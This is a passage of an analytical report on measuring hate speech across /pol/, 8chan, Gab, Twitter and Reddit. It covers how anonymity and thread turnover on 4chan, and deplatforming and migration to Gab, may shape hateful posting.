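Labeling comments by hand gives a higher rate of hate speech for /pol/ than the word list does. In April 2019, researchers randomly sampled about 2,000 comments from each of three forums: /pol/, a board of the same name on 8chan, and r/The_Donald, a Reddit forum for Donald Trump's supporters. 8chan was a smaller and more extreme imitation of 4chan. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, had posted there the month before. Two trained coders labeled the comments and agreed closely on a sample they both read.

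The coders found hate speech in 24% of /pol/ comments, 34.4% of 8chan comments and 13.8% of r/The_Donald comments. The margin of error at this sample size is about two percentage points, so the ranking is reliable for the month sampled. Jews were by far the most frequent target overall, followed by Black people. The coders also counted attacks on political opponents, which many definitions of hate speech exclude, so a narrower definition would give somewhat lower totals.

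The coders separated explicit hate, meaning insults and threats, from implicit hate, such as stereotypes, conspiracy theories about a group and praise for Nazi ideas. Explicit hate appeared in 16.5% of /pol/ comments, more than three times the 5% rate on r/The_Donald. When implicit hate is included, the rate on /pol/ was 1.7 times that on r/The_Donald. On r/The_Donald, 64% of the hateful comments contained only implicit hate, compared with 31% on /pol/.

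This is direct evidence that word lists exaggerate the gap between /pol/ and sites where people avoid slurs. Reddit's rules may explain part of the difference in style, since the researchers could collect only comments that moderators had left up. The 13.8% figure comes from r/The_Donald, one of Reddit's most extreme large communities, so it does not describe Reddit as a whole.

Davey and colleagues' August 2022 survey of five platforms, hosted on Ofcom's website, is broader but less informative about rates. A classifier labelled 26,085 of the 32,902 messages from /pol/'s British posters, or 79%, as plausibly hateful. The share was 14% on Twitter and under 1% on both Facebook and Instagram. On Reddit, where analysts judged the messages instead, it was 2%.

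These are shares of keyword matches, not of all posts, so a site where people rarely used the keywords but always used them hatefully would score 100%. Ranking the platforms by raw counts would be even more misleading. Twitter accounts for 93% of the hateful messages in the study because it was large and at that time let researchers collect nearly everything public. On Facebook and Instagram, the researchers could see only original posts from larger or verified accounts, pages and groups, and none of the comments, where people do much of their arguing. Reddit's search tool returned about 1,000 results per query. For these reasons, Davey and colleagues warn readers not to compare the platforms.

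The researchers also ran a smaller test of how many hateful posts disappear from mainstream sites, which affects every comparison with those sites. They collected new posts from September 5 to 18, 2022, and looked for them again on September 27. By then, 26% of the hateful messages on Reddit were gone, along with 18% on Twitter, 15% on Instagram and 12% on Facebook. The test can't show whether moderators or users removed them. Either way, anyone who collects old posts from these sites will find less hate than users saw at the time.

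### One hashtag on three networks

Sites may differ in their hate-word rates just because their users discuss different things. Šipka, Hannák and Urman (2021) reduced this problem in *Comparing the Language of QAnon-related content on Parler, Gab, and Twitter* by comparing posts with the same hashtag, #QAnon. QAnon is a conspiracy theory that Trump was secretly fighting a ring of satanic child traffickers. The study used English posts from December 7, 2020 to January 10, 2021, a period that included the attack on the US Capitol. It covered 12,325 tweets, 6,708 Gab posts and 78,892 posts from Parler, a network popular with American conservatives that went offline just after the attack.

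Gab had the highest share of posts containing hate words, at 4.77%, compared with 2.8% on Twitter and 2.66% on Parler. The researchers made their own cuts to the Hatebase word list, so these rates don't show whether Gab had become more or less hateful since 2018.

The platforms ranked differently on Perspective's scores. Parler had the highest scores for severe toxicity and identity attacks, and Gab was close to Twitter on both. Gab posts were less likely than tweets to count as insulting.

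Parler's high scores came largely from its hashtags. In three quarters of Parler posts, hashtags outnumbered all other words, often in long blocks that had little to do with the rest of the message. When Šipka and colleagues rescored the posts without hashtags, Parler's average severe toxicity fell below that of the other two sites, except for a jump after January 6.

The low scores on Gab are harder to explain. Much of the Twitter discussion was critical of QAnon, and people who mock a conspiracy theory can be insulting without attacking any group. On Gab, people mostly discussed the conspiracies themselves, and a claim about a secret ring of traffickers can be calm in tone. Perspective would score the mockery higher, but the word list would not because it ignores tone.

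Gab's higher rate of hate words may partly reflect its longer posts, which have more chances to include a listed word. Gab posts averaged 61 words and tweets 23, or about 35 and 19 without hashtags. By the second measure, Gab posts were nearly twice as long, and Gab's hate-word rate was 1.7 times Twitter's. The Gab sample also came from only 501 users, so a few prolific ones could have shifted the result. Twitter had been removing QAnon content since July 2020, and the deleted tweets were probably worse than those that remained.

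### Change over time

Antisemitic language became more common on both /pol/ and Gab between mid-2016 and January 2018. In *A Quantitative Approach to Understanding Online Antisemitism*, Zannettou, Finkelstein and colleagues (2018) counted the terms "Jew", "white", "black", a slur for Jews and a slur for Black people in 67 million /pol/ posts and 36 million Gab posts.

By the end of the period, Gab users were writing 61 times as many posts with the antisemitic slur as at the start, partly because the total number of posts had risen eightfold. The slur's share of all posts rose about 7.5 times. On /pol/, where total posting fell by 5%, the slur's share rose 2.8 times. The share of posts with the slur for Black people rose 4.5 times on Gab and by about a third on /pol/. The share of posts with the word "black" fell slightly on both sites, so the increase in slurs did not simply follow from more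 talk about race.

Gab's figures are less reliable because its starting rates depend on a small number of early users. Some of the rise may reflect who joined later more than any change in how existing users wrote. The researchers also found that antisemitic content increased, in some cases more than doubling, after major political events such as the 2016 presidential election and the August 2017 "Unite the Right" rally, a white nationalist gathering in Charlottesville, Virginia.

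The same data suggest that /pol/ has so many more hate words than Gab partly because its users are much readier to use slurs. The slur for Black people was about seven times as common on /pol/, appearing in 2.6% of posts there and 0.4% on Gab. The word "Jew" was only 1.4 times as common, appearing in about 3% of posts on /pol/ and 2% on Gab. The researchers read 100 random posts containing that word from each site and judged 42 from each to be hateful. Multiplying the two rates shows that these hateful posts were close to equally common on the two sites, at about 1.2% of all posts on /pol/ and 0.9% on Gab. With samples of 100, a difference that small could be due to chance.

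Comparing figures from different studies can't extend the trend past January 2018. The word list gave 12% for /pol/ in 2016 and human coders found 24% in 2019, but the coders also counted implicit hate, so the difference doesn't mean that hate speech doubled. Counts of hateful posts can't extend the trend either unless they are adjusted for the total number of posts. Papasavva and colleagues collected 44.6 million /pol/ posts from 2017 and 39.4 million from 2018, so the number of hateful posts could have fallen even if their share had not. The newest measurements above are from August 2022 for /pol/ and January 2021 for Gab, too old to describe either site in late 2026.

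### Which rankings hold across methods

The table lists the main figures. Rates are comparable within a row, with the reservations already given, but not between rows.

| Measure | Dates | /pol/ | Gab | Twitter | Other sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a word from the shared list | /pol/ and Twitter 2016; Gab 2016–18; BitChute 2019 | 12% | 5.4% | 2.2% | 4chan international 7.3%, 4chan sports 6.3%, BitChute comments 10% |
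| Toxicity score above 0.5 | /pol/ 2016–19; others 2016–17 | 37% | 19.4% | 13% | |
| Toxicity score above 0.8 | 2016–17 | | 6.5% | 5.5% | |
| Toxicity score above 0.9, categorized posts only | 2016–17 | | 2.4% | | |
| High toxicity and attack scores plus a slur | 2016–17 | | 0.12% | 0.03% | |
| Hateful according to human coders | April 2019 | 24% | | | 8chan 34.4%, r/The_Donald 13.8% |
| #QAnon posts with a hate word | Dec. 2020–Jan. 2021 | | 4.77% | 2.8% | Parler 2.66% |
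| Keyword matches judged hateful | August 2022 | 79% | | 14% | Reddit 2%, Facebook and Instagram under 1% |

The evidence is strongest for ranking /pol/ above Twitter. /pol/ had 5.5 times as many posts with hate words and nearly three times as many with toxicity scores above 0.5. False matches can't explain the gap in hate words, because they are rarer on /pol/. Even if every match on Twitter were hateful and only one in five on /pol/ were, /pol/ would still have slightly more hateful posts. Twitter could match /pol/ only if it had a great deal of hate speech without slurs.

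/pol/ also scores about twice as high as Gab for both hate words and toxicity. However, both measures respond strongly to slurs and swearing, the most distinctive features of 4chan's style. The sites nearly tied on hateful posts about Jews, which suggests that their users may have differed more in how they expressed their beliefs than in the beliefs themselves. Settling the question would require people to code random posts from both sites, which none of these studies did.

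Gab had more hate speech than Twitter by every measure that required a slur, with ratios from 1.7 to 4.7, although longer posts may explain some of the smaller ratios. For toxicity alone, the ratio was at most 1.5, and Gab did not lead in the #QAnon posts. Someone who read both sites in those years would probably have found Gab noticeably more racist but only slightly ruder.

The positions of 8chan and BitChute in the ranking each depend on a single study. The ranking omits Reddit as a whole, Facebook and Instagram because the only figures for them are shares of keyword matches. These platforms may well have had less hate speech than Twitter, but those figures can't establish that.

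## How anonymity and disappearing threads shape /pol/

Users on /pol/ have no name to protect, and their threads soon disappear. People often blame these features for the board's hate speech, and both probably matter. They can't be the whole explanation, though, because 4chan's sports and international boards share them, and in 2016 those boards' hate-word rates were only a little over half of /pol/'s.

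### The life of a thread

4chan's catalog for /pol/ lists a fixed number of live threads. New threads start at the top, and every reply "bumps" a thread back there. A thread that nobody answers moves down one place each time someone starts a new thread or bumps one from below it. To make room for a new thread, 4chan removes the one at the bottom, which has gone longest without a post.

Each thread can be bumped only a limited number of times, which Papasavva and colleagues give as 300 for /pol/. After that, people can keep posting in the thread, but their posts no longer raise it, so even a very active thread sinks. When it drops out of the catalog, 4chan archives the final version for seven days and then deletes it. In its early years, 4chan had no archive and deleted threads as soon as they dropped out. Other websites save copies that last much longer.

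How long a thread lasts depends on how busy the board is. If the catalog is always full, the average thread lasts for the time users take to start enough new threads to fill it. In *4chan and /b/*, Bernstein, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2011) recorded 5.6 million posts in 482,559 threads on /b/, 4chan's "random" board, over two weeks in the summer of 2010. The catalog had 225 places and users started a thread about every 2.5 seconds, which implies an average life of 9.4 minutes, close to the 9.1 minutes the researchers measured. Half the threads were gone within 3.9 minutes, and 43% never got a reply.

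Threads on /pol/ last longer than the 3.9 minutes that writers often cite for 4chan. In Papasavva and colleagues' data, /pol/ users started about 2,800 threads a day between 2016 and 2019, or one every 30 seconds. If /pol/'s catalog were the size of /b/'s, the average thread would have lasted about two hours. That is short compared with threads on Reddit or Facebook, but long enough for users to argue with each other.

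Users have some control over how long a thread lasts. On /b/, about 2% of replies contained "bump" or a variant, usually to keep a thread alive. Users who dislike a thread can add the command "sage" to a reply, which then counts toward the limit but doesn't move the thread back to the top. Under 1% of replies on /b/ did this, so users seem to have been more interested in promoting threads than in burying them.

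### Names, IDs and flags

On /b/, 90% of posts carried the default name "Anonymous". The names on the other 10% did little to identify the posters, because anyone can type any name. The closest comparison Bernstein and colleagues could find was the technology site Slashdot, where 19% of comments were anonymous.

Tripcodes are an exception to /pol/'s anonymity. A user enters a name and password, and 4chan converts the password into a string of characters that appears beside the name. Only someone who knows the password can produce the same string, so readers can link an author's posts across threads. Whoever wrote as "Q", the source of the QAnon conspiracy theory, reportedly used tripcodes on 4chan and 8chan to prove that new messages were authentic.

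Few /pol/ users identify themselves with tripcodes. Papasavva and colleagues counted about 311,000 posts with tripcodes in 2016, 366,000 in 2017, 206,000 in 2018 and 117,000 in 2019. These were 1.4%, 0.8%, 0.5% and 0.4% of each year's posts. The percentages in their paper are lower because they divide each count by all posts from the whole three and a half years. Tripcodes became rarer, but this barely changed the board's anonymity, since almost 99% of posts already had no tripcode in 2016.

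/pol/ also attaches a poster ID to each post, which 4chan generates from the user's cookies and IP address. Because the ID changes with each thread, readers can tell who said what within a thread but can't track anyone from one thread to another. IDs also make it harder for one person to pose as several. Hine and colleagues used them to count the posters in 72,725 /pol/ threads from August and September 2016. The longest threads, which had reached the bump limit, had a median of 134 posters, compared with 5 in other threads.

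Posts on /pol/ display a flag for the poster's country. 4chan determines the country from the IP address, partly to stop users from pretending to post from a place in the news. Users can replace the real flag with a "troll flag" representing a political or religious identity. The most popular was "Nazi", which appeared on 1.2 million posts, or just under 1% of the total.

4chan users are anonymous to each other but not to 4chan or the police, because 4chan logs IP addresses and hands them over in response to subpoenas. This puts users at real risk if they make criminal threats, but not if they post legal slurs.

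### How the design could encourage provocation

On a site with lasting accounts, people who write a vicious post can lose friends, followers or the account itself, whereas on 4chan their next post carries no reputation from the last. Bernstein and colleagues point out that anonymity also prevents /b/ users from holding an ignored thread against the person who started it, so users are free to experiment and repeat whatever gets a response.

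Users can respond to a 4chan post only by replying, because the site has no likes, votes or followers. Hine and colleagues suggest that this may encourage users to make their posts as inflammatory as possible. In their 2016 data, 57% of /pol/ posts received no direct reply, compared with 49% on the international board. But /pol/ posts that did receive replies averaged more of them, about 1.9 compared with 1.6. This pattern is consistent with a minority of provocative posts drawing most of the attention.

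Factors other than provocation also draw replies. Posts under the Chinese flag got the most, at 1.57 per post, and had one of the highest hate-word rates. Posts under the Egyptian flag got 1.33, although Arab countries had some of the lowest hate-word rates. Hine and colleagues suspect that users reply to some posts because their flags are rare. They did not compare replies to hateful and harmless posts in the same threads, which would test more directly whether hateful posts draw more replies.

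Fast turnover could have a similar effect. The median /b/ thread spent a total of five seconds on the board's first page, so an opening post had to attract attention almost at once. A shocking picture or an insult may do that better than a careful argument. Yet the most successful threads on /b/ were fairly harmless. In the longest-lived, which lasted 6.2 hours, a pagan took questions about paganism. The thread that spent the most time on the first page was a game in which the last digit of a user's post number decided which secret the user had to confess. Fast turnover seems to favor any post that people want to answer immediately, whether it is hostile or not.

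Bernstein and colleagues also suggest that deletion may increase participation, since a thread survives only if people keep posting in it. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test, but are more confident that deletion favors material that users like enough to save on their own computers and post again. This process helped produce captioned pictures of cats on /b/, and on /pol/ the saved material would include racist memes.

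The other mechanism is slang. Without names or scores, users show they belong by writing and posting pictures as insiders do. Images on /b/ go in and out of fashion, and regulars tell people who use them badly to spend more time reading before they post. One test for newcomers was to reproduce a symbol of three triangles from a video game. Copying it from another post ruined the alignment, so only people who knew the character codes could get it right.

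Much of this insider language is offensive. /b/ users add an anti-gay slur to the end of words for many groups, including newcomers and the British. Bernstein and colleagues describe such language as part of the group's identity. If the same is true of /pol/, newcomers who want to fit in have to learn its slurs, whatever they think of the people targeted. This may help explain why hate words are common even on 4chan's sports board.

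### Disinhibition and group identity

Psychologists have two main theories of how anonymity affects behavior, and they make different predictions about a board like /pol/.

In *The Online Disinhibition Effect*, Suler (2004) proposed that people say things online that they would not say in person because six features of online life weaken their usual restraints. Users are anonymous, can't be seen, and may not get an immediate reply. They also tend to imagine the voice and character of whoever they are talking to, treat online life as a game with its own rules, and forget about status and authority. Anonymity lets them separate what they do online from the rest of their lives, to the point of believing that the behavior "[isn't] me at all".

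Disinhibition can have benign effects as well as cruel ones. About 10% of the opening posts that Bernstein and colleagues classified on /b/ asked for advice or recommendations, often about intimate matters that people might not raise under their own names. Suler rejects the claim that disinhibition reveals a person's true self. He treats politeness at work and abuse online as equally real parts of the same person. On this view, a hateful post on /pol/ is real behavior, but it doesn't prove that its author holds a secret conviction.

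Suler's article is a theoretical essay and reports no data. It explains why people are ruder online than in person better than it explains why /pol/ is worse than Twitter, because Twitter users can't see each other either. Of the six causes Suler gives, anonymity differs most clearly between the two sites.

The other theory is the social identity model of deindividuation effects, or SIDE, which Reicher, Spears and Postmes set out in 1995. Older theories held that people in a crowd lose their sense of self and with it their self-control. *Disclosing Group Members’ Identities Reduces Cooperation*, a paper on a field experiment, explains that under SIDE, by contrast, people who can't tell a group's members apart pay less attention to individuals and more to the group, and follow its norms more closely. Anonymity therefore makes football hooligans more violent and members of a helpful group more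 helpful. This happens only if people identify with the group to some degree and know its norms.

SIDE also has a strategic part, which *Self-control in Online Discussions* summarizes as the use of anonymity to ignore hierarchies and break society's rules without punishment. A /pol/ user can therefore follow the board's norms and break those of nearly everyone else in the same post.

/pol/ meets SIDE's conditions unusually well. Nearly all its users post under the same name, and the slang makes the norms obvious within minutes. Bernstein and colleagues thought anonymity was probably creating a strong communal identity on /b/ for the same reason. If Suler's account were complete, anonymity should make people less restrained on any board, whereas SIDE predicts more hostility only where hostility is already normal.

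### Experiments and policy changes

Experiments conflict on whether anonymity makes people more hostile. In a 1969 experiment by Zimbardo, participants wearing hoods gave other participants longer electric shocks than those wearing name tags did. *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition* reviews later studies of "flaming", or hostile messages. In a 2002 study, anonymous people online flamed more than people talking face to face. In a 2001 study, people flamed more when others could see their names or addresses. Comparisons with face-to-face conversation are hard to interpret because typing to a stranger differs from talking to one in many ways besides anonymity.

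The same paper reports an experiment that separated some of these differences. The researchers assigned 142 students in Israel to eight conditions, varying whether the students were anonymous, were visible and had eye contact. Lack of eye contact significantly increased flaming. Anonymity had no significant effect by itself, though it interacted with eye contact. With only about 71 people on each side of a comparison, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of anonymity. People on mainstream social networks rarely have eye contact either, so its absence can't explain why /pol/ is more hateful than those networks.

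Other experiments suggest that anonymity matters most when people see others being aggressive. In Zimmerman and Ybarra's *Online Aggression* (2016), groups played a word game and then wrote blog posts about it. Anonymous participants were more aggressive than identifiable ones, and the difference seemed greater after they had seen others behave aggressively. Rösner and Krämer's *Verbal Venting in the Social Web* (2016) studied both anonymity and group norms in online comments. According to *A new variation of modern prejudice*, a paper on anti-feminism among young Korean men, their work suggests that anonymity does harm only in groups that already condone bad behavior. Both results fit SIDE better than the idea that anonymity causes a general loss of restraint.

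Identifying people can even make them behave worse. In the field experiment on cooperation, a public goods game, players decided how much to contribute to a fund that benefited their whole group. They cooperated less when the researchers disclosed who was in their group. But Bernstein and colleagues cite earlier games in which players cooperated less when they had no record of each other's past behavior. A record of past behavior may therefore encourage cooperation more than a name does.

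The best evidence here that having a reputation to lose restrains people comes from Naver, South Korea's largest web portal. When Naver made every commenter's past comments public, the number of comments per day fell by 38% and the number of malicious ones by 70%, according to figures cited in the paper on Korean anti-feminism. The malicious share of comments therefore roughly halved. But this is a simple before-and-after comparison, and some of the worst commenters may have moved to other sites.

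*Automatic verbal aggression detection for Russian and American imageboards* (2016) describes research that found people express negative emotions more readily on Whisper, where posts are anonymous, than on Twitter. But Whisper is designed for sharing secrets and confessions, so its users might write more about their troubles even under their own names.

Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, dispute the popular view that anonymity is a principal cause of online aggression. They studied "firestorms", sudden waves of outrage against politicians, companies and celebrities, and interpreted them as attempts to enforce social norms. People who believe they are punishing a wrongdoer may see no reason to hide, and may even want credit. Some /pol/ users probably see their attacks on minorities as this kind of punishment. But most of them could expect trouble from employers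 or family if they posted the same words under their own names, so anonymity matters more to them than to someone denouncing a corrupt politician.

### Comparing 4chan's boards

Comparing 4chan's boards with each other is a more direct test, because they run on the same software. The table compares the three boards that Hine and colleagues studied in the summer of 2016. The tripcode shares and daily thread counts are calculated from their totals.

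| | /pol/ | International | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a tripcode | 1.6% | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Poster IDs | Yes | No | No |
| Country flags | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bump limit | 300 | 300 | 500 |
| New threads per day | 2,900 | 730 | 380 |
| Direct replies per post | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Posts with a hate word | 12% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

Anonymity alone does not explain the differences in the last row. Judging by tripcodes, the international board was slightly more anonymous than /pol/, yet its hate-word rate was much lower. /pol/ was also the only one of the three with poster IDs, which should improve behavior if people care about their standing within a thread. /pol/ might have been even worse without them.

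Other sites support the same conclusion. Gab gives its users lasting accounts and still had a higher hate-word rate than Twitter, so people can evidently be hateful without anonymity. 8chan was as anonymous as 4chan, but human coders found more hate speech on its version of /pol/ than on 4chan's.

The hate-word rate on 4chan's sports board was about four percentage points above Twitter's, and /pol/'s was nearly six points above the sports board's. 4chan's anonymity, slang and light moderation could explain some of the gap between the sports board and Twitter. The gap between /pol/ and the sports board must depend on something that differs between the two boards.

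Anonymity could be widening the difference in hate speech between /pol/ and the sports board, even though both are anonymous. If SIDE is right, anonymity strengthens hostile norms on /pol/ and milder ones on the sports board, so requiring names might reduce hate speech a lot on /pol/ and hardly at all on the sports board. A comparison of boards that are all anonymous can't rule this out.

Comparing the boards is a much weaker test of ephemerality, because their threads turn over at different speeds. /pol/ had about four times as many new threads per day as the international board and nearly eight times as many as the sports board. Unless /pol/'s catalog was much larger, its threads disappeared sooner. The three boards rank in the same order for new threads, replies per post and hate words, as one would expect if fast turnover and competition for replies encouraged hate. But with only three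 boards, the match could easily be a coincidence.

### A Russian comparison

Hine and colleagues cite Potapova and Gordeev's *Determination of the Internet Anonymity Influence on the Level of Aggression* (2015) as finding no correlation between anonymity and aggression on mainly Russian-language sites. Potapova and Gordeev calculated the percentage of each site's vocabulary that was obscene, excluding common function words. The figure was 3.55% for 4chan and 0.81% for 2ch, a Russian imageboard that is also anonymous. It was 1.37% for MDK, a public group on the Russian social network VK, where users have profiles, and 0.01% for iichan, an anonymous Russian board with active moderators.

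This is weak evidence about anonymity. The MDK sample contained only 3,556 messages, many of them from a thread in which users repeated the same words to trade virtual gifts. 4chan's figure is for English and the others are for Russian, so the two languages' lists of obscene words may not be equivalent. The study also compared swearing rather than aggression. The researchers read 2,656 messages for aggression, but all of them came from 2ch, so they could not compare them with messages from a site with named users.

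A sample of messages from 2ch suggests that swearing is a poor indicator of aggression. Of the 333 aggressive messages, only 175 used offensive words, while another 218 messages contained profanity but no aggression. In 70 messages, or 2.6% of the sample, the aggression targeted an ethnic group.

The result for iichan is more useful because its users were as anonymous as those of 2ch, but its software blocked messages containing obscene words and its moderators often banned people who broke the rules. A word filter will reduce the number of listed words, but users may have been just as hostile in cleaner language. Still, iichan shows that the owners of an anonymous board can keep it from looking like 4chan.

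### Topic, norms and moderation

The most obvious difference between /pol/ and the sports board is the topic. People arguing about immigration or Israel have more reason to mention ethnic and religious groups than people watching a football game. To measure how much topic matters, researchers could compare posts on the same subject from different boards, such as posts about refugees on /pol/ and on the international board. If the rates of hate speech were similar, topic would explain most of the gap between /pol/ and the sports board.

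The effect of norms is harder to isolate, because /pol/'s norms could change how people write or attract people who are already hateful. Tripcodes offer a way to separate these explanations. Hine and colleagues' data contain 188,849 posts with tripcodes, and some posters may have used the same tripcode on more than one board. If those people used more slurs on /pol/ than on the sports board, their personal beliefs couldn't explain the difference. People who use tripcodes are unusual on 4chan, though, and might adapt to a board more or less than other users do.

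Laxer moderation on /pol/ than on the other two boards probably also explains part of the gap. Moderation can discourage people from writing hateful posts or remove the posts afterward. Hine and colleagues' data exclude posts that janitors had already deleted, so if janitors deleted many hateful posts on the sports board, its users may have written more hate speech than the 6.3% measured there. Saving posts as soon as they appear and checking later which ones had gone would show how much janitors removed.

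None of these comparisons would show what happens when anonymity itself changes. 4chan could provide the best evidence by switching poster IDs on or off on one board and leaving the other boards unchanged. If hate speech then changed only on that board, the IDs would be the likely cause. The experiment would test a mild form of accountability, since an ID lasts for only one thread. A trial of lasting pseudonyms would be more informative, but 4chan has little reason to run one.

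Researchers can study turnover without 4chan's help. On /b/, threads lasted longest between 9 and 10 in the morning, US Eastern time, and expired fastest in the early evening. If competition for attention makes people more hateful, opening posts on /pol/ should contain more hate words during that board's busy hours. The mix of countries posting also changes with the time of day, so researchers could use the flags to compare posts from the same country at busy and quiet hours. Papasavva and colleagues' public dataset of 134.5 million posts includes the necessary times and flags.

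## How bans elsewhere and follower networks shape Gab

Gab has neither /pol/'s anonymity nor its disappearing threads, so its hate speech must have other causes. Gab's loose rules explain why hateful posts stayed up, but not why people wrote them. That probably depended more on who joined and whose posts were widely read.

### Who joined

Gab's early users came mostly from one part of the political spectrum. When Zannettou and colleagues ranked its accounts, Milo Yiannopoulos, a far-right provocateur whom Twitter had banned, had the most followers, with 45,060. Torba had 38,101 and the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones 17,613. The researchers saw no obvious opponents of the alt-right, a loose far-right movement, among the most-followed accounts, many of which belonged to people in that movement. About a fifth of users had written their own profile text. The most common word in these profiles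 was "MAGA", Trump's slogan, though only about 4% contained it.

Sign-ups peaked in November 2016, the month of the US presidential election, and in August 2017, the month of the Charlottesville rally. Posting also changed noticeably around the rally, and again when Twitter banned some abusive users that December. The timing suggests that Gab attracted both people excited by white nationalist politics and people in trouble on other sites. But monthly totals don't show why people joined, and Google's removal of Gab's app in August 2017 also gave Gab publicity.

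The number of accounts on Gab later grew a great deal. Rye, Blackburn and Beverly (2020), in *Reading In-Between the Lines*, requested every account number in turn and found 1.3 million accounts. Many had never posted, followed nobody and had no followers.

### What people posted after Twitter suspended them

*Banned* (Mitts, 2021) tested whether Twitter's suspensions made people more hateful on Gab. Mitts collected posts from 93,004 Gab users and found Twitter accounts with the same screen names for 30,444 of them. Manual checks confirmed that the matched accounts belonged to the same people. Twitter suspended 2,200 of these users between September 2020 and February 2021. The results describe only the 745 suspended users who actively posted on Gab during the study.

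To measure hate, Mitts trained ten classifiers on 124,000 posts from Twitter and Gab that research assistants had labeled. Each classifier covered one category, such as hatred of Jews, hatred of immigrants or support for white supremacy, and used a post's words to estimate the probability that the post belonged to that category. Mitts added the ten probabilities to get an index from 0 to 10, which averaged 1.06 for tweets and 3.13 for the same group's Gab posts.

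The index is more useful for making comparisons than for measuring how much hate there was. Taken literally, the scores would mean that 29% of these Gab posts expressed hatred of Asians, which is implausible. The scores are probably too high because Mitts gave the classifiers extra copies of the rare hateful posts during training. Some categories were also broad. Criticism of open borders counted as hatred of immigrants, and "#trump2020" was among the words that best predicted support for white supremacy.

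The 745 users averaged 2.62 on the index before their suspension and 0.45 points (17%) higher in the 90 days afterward. But hate speech on Gab was rising generally, so Mitts also subtracted the change among users whom Twitter had not suspended. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the suspensions. Mitts applied it twice, first with all the unsuspended users and then with a smaller group who had posted similar amounts of hate on Gab.

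| Days after suspension | Simple increase | Increase beyond all unsuspended users | Increase beyond similar users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.28* |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 90 | 0.45 | 0.15* | 0.30* |

*Not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Suspended users became more hateful than the comparison groups over the first month, by about 10% of their earlier average in one comparison and 17% in the other. The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker, because unsuspended users' scores also rose over 90 days, by 0.30 points, two thirds of the increase among suspended users.

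Mitts argues that the timing of Twitter's suspensions was close to arbitrary, because suspended users had not been posting more and more hateful tweets beforehand. However, many suspensions came in early January 2021, around the attack on the US Capitol, when hate speech on Gab was also increasing. Mitts gave unsuspended users random "suspension" dates for comparison. Unless those dates clustered in the same weeks, some of the apparent effect of suspension could be a reaction to the attack.

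The study does not establish why suspended users changed. Mitts suggests that people may become radicalized gradually as they spend time among extremists, since the increase relative to similar users was clear only after a week. But the increase relative to all unsuspended users was largest on the first day, which fits anger at Twitter better. The abstract refers to "engagement with hate speech", but the study measured what people wrote, not what they read or liked.

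### Whether bans reduce hate or move it

Supporters of bans argue that extremists need publicity to recruit, and that small sites provide less of it. Mitts cites the far-right group Britain First, which had more than 1.8 million Facebook followers before Facebook banned it in 2018. It moved to Gab and Telegram but did not attract a comparable following. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that both temporary and permanent bans reduced the online attention influencers received.

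Critics reply that extremists regroup on sites that are harder for authorities to monitor. Before the Capitol attack, activists coordinated on Gab, 4chan and Parler even though Facebook and Twitter had banned many of their accounts. Bans can also give users a grievance. Mitts compares suspended users to people in China who, according to research by Margaret Roberts, became more likely to seek out forbidden information after the government censored their posts. Some critics also worry that bans will leave people with different politics on separate sites, so they rarely talk to each other.

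Studies of Reddit support both sides. After Reddit banned several hateful communities in 2015, most of their members left the site, and those who stayed used much less hate speech. *The Great Ban* (2024) examined a much larger set of Reddit bans. The 13,963 users who stayed had a lower median toxicity afterward, but most of those whose toxicity changed substantially became more toxic.

People who moved elsewhere often behaved worse, but there were fewer of them. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) followed r/The_Donald and r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of sex, to new sites. Both communities had fewer active users, newcomers and posts after moving. Posts per member rose, mainly because the most active people had moved; individual users posted less than before. The researchers warned that the smaller communities might become more toxic and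 radical.

*Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) compared users' messages on Reddit with those they later posted on Voat, a less moderated imitation. About 20% of a typical user's messages were toxic on r/GreatAwakening, a forum for QAnon believers, compared with almost 40% on Voat. Toxicity rose by 10.3 percentage points among those who left Reddit entirely and by 7.5 points among those who stayed active there. Among members of r/FatPeopleHate, however, it rose by 5.2 points for those who left and 10.5 for those who stayed, so losing contact with a mainstream site can't fully explain the increase.

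The Gab study closest to Mitts's is *Understanding the effect of deplatforming on social networks* (2021). Ali and colleagues found that people suspended from Twitter or Reddit became more active and more toxic on Gab, but that their potential audience shrank.

These findings are compatible because average hatefulness, the total amount of hate speech and its audience can change in different directions. Suppose someone writes ten hateful posts a month on Twitter and ten on Gab. If Twitter bans them and their hateful posts on Gab increase by 17%, their monthly total falls from 20 to about 12. To return to 20, they would also have to post about 70% more often on Gab. Even then, fewer people would probably see the posts, though a larger share of those readers might be sympathetic.

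The bans that followed the Capitol attack helped Gab grow. *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming* (Buntain, Innes and colleagues, 2023) found a sustained increase in engagement with Gab, measured on Twitter, Reddit and Google Trends. Hate speech on Gab also rose well above its level in previous months, according to PsyPost's *Study sheds light on how deplatforming after the Jan 6 riot impacted the wider online ecosystem*. Hate speech also spiked on Twitter that week, so some of the increase on Gab may have come from the political crisis rather than from new users.

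Shutting down one fringe site can send its users to another. Parler was offline from January 11 to February 25, 2021. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* used panels covering 112,705 people and found that Gab and the video site Rumble prospered during that time. The shutdown made Parler's active users more likely to visit other fringe sites on a given day, by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 on phones, and their total activity on fringe sites did not fall.

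Mitts's book *Safe Havens for Hate* (2025) draws on data about more than a hundred militant and hate organizations. According to Tech Policy Press' *Platform convergence and the limits of technical solutions to counter online hate*, the book reports that suspended Twitter users on Gab were also more likely to engage with content from the Oath Keepers, an American militia. The migration data described here predate late 2022, when Musk bought Twitter and began readmitting banned users. People now have less reason to leave X for Gab, so the flow of users may have slowed or reversed.

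### How hateful users' posts spread on Gab

Mathew, Dutt and colleagues (2019) asked in *Spread of hate speech in online social media* whether hateful users on Gab reached more people than other users did. They collected 21 million posts by 341,000 users from October 2016 to June 2018, then classified the users, rather than individual posts, as hateful or non-hateful.

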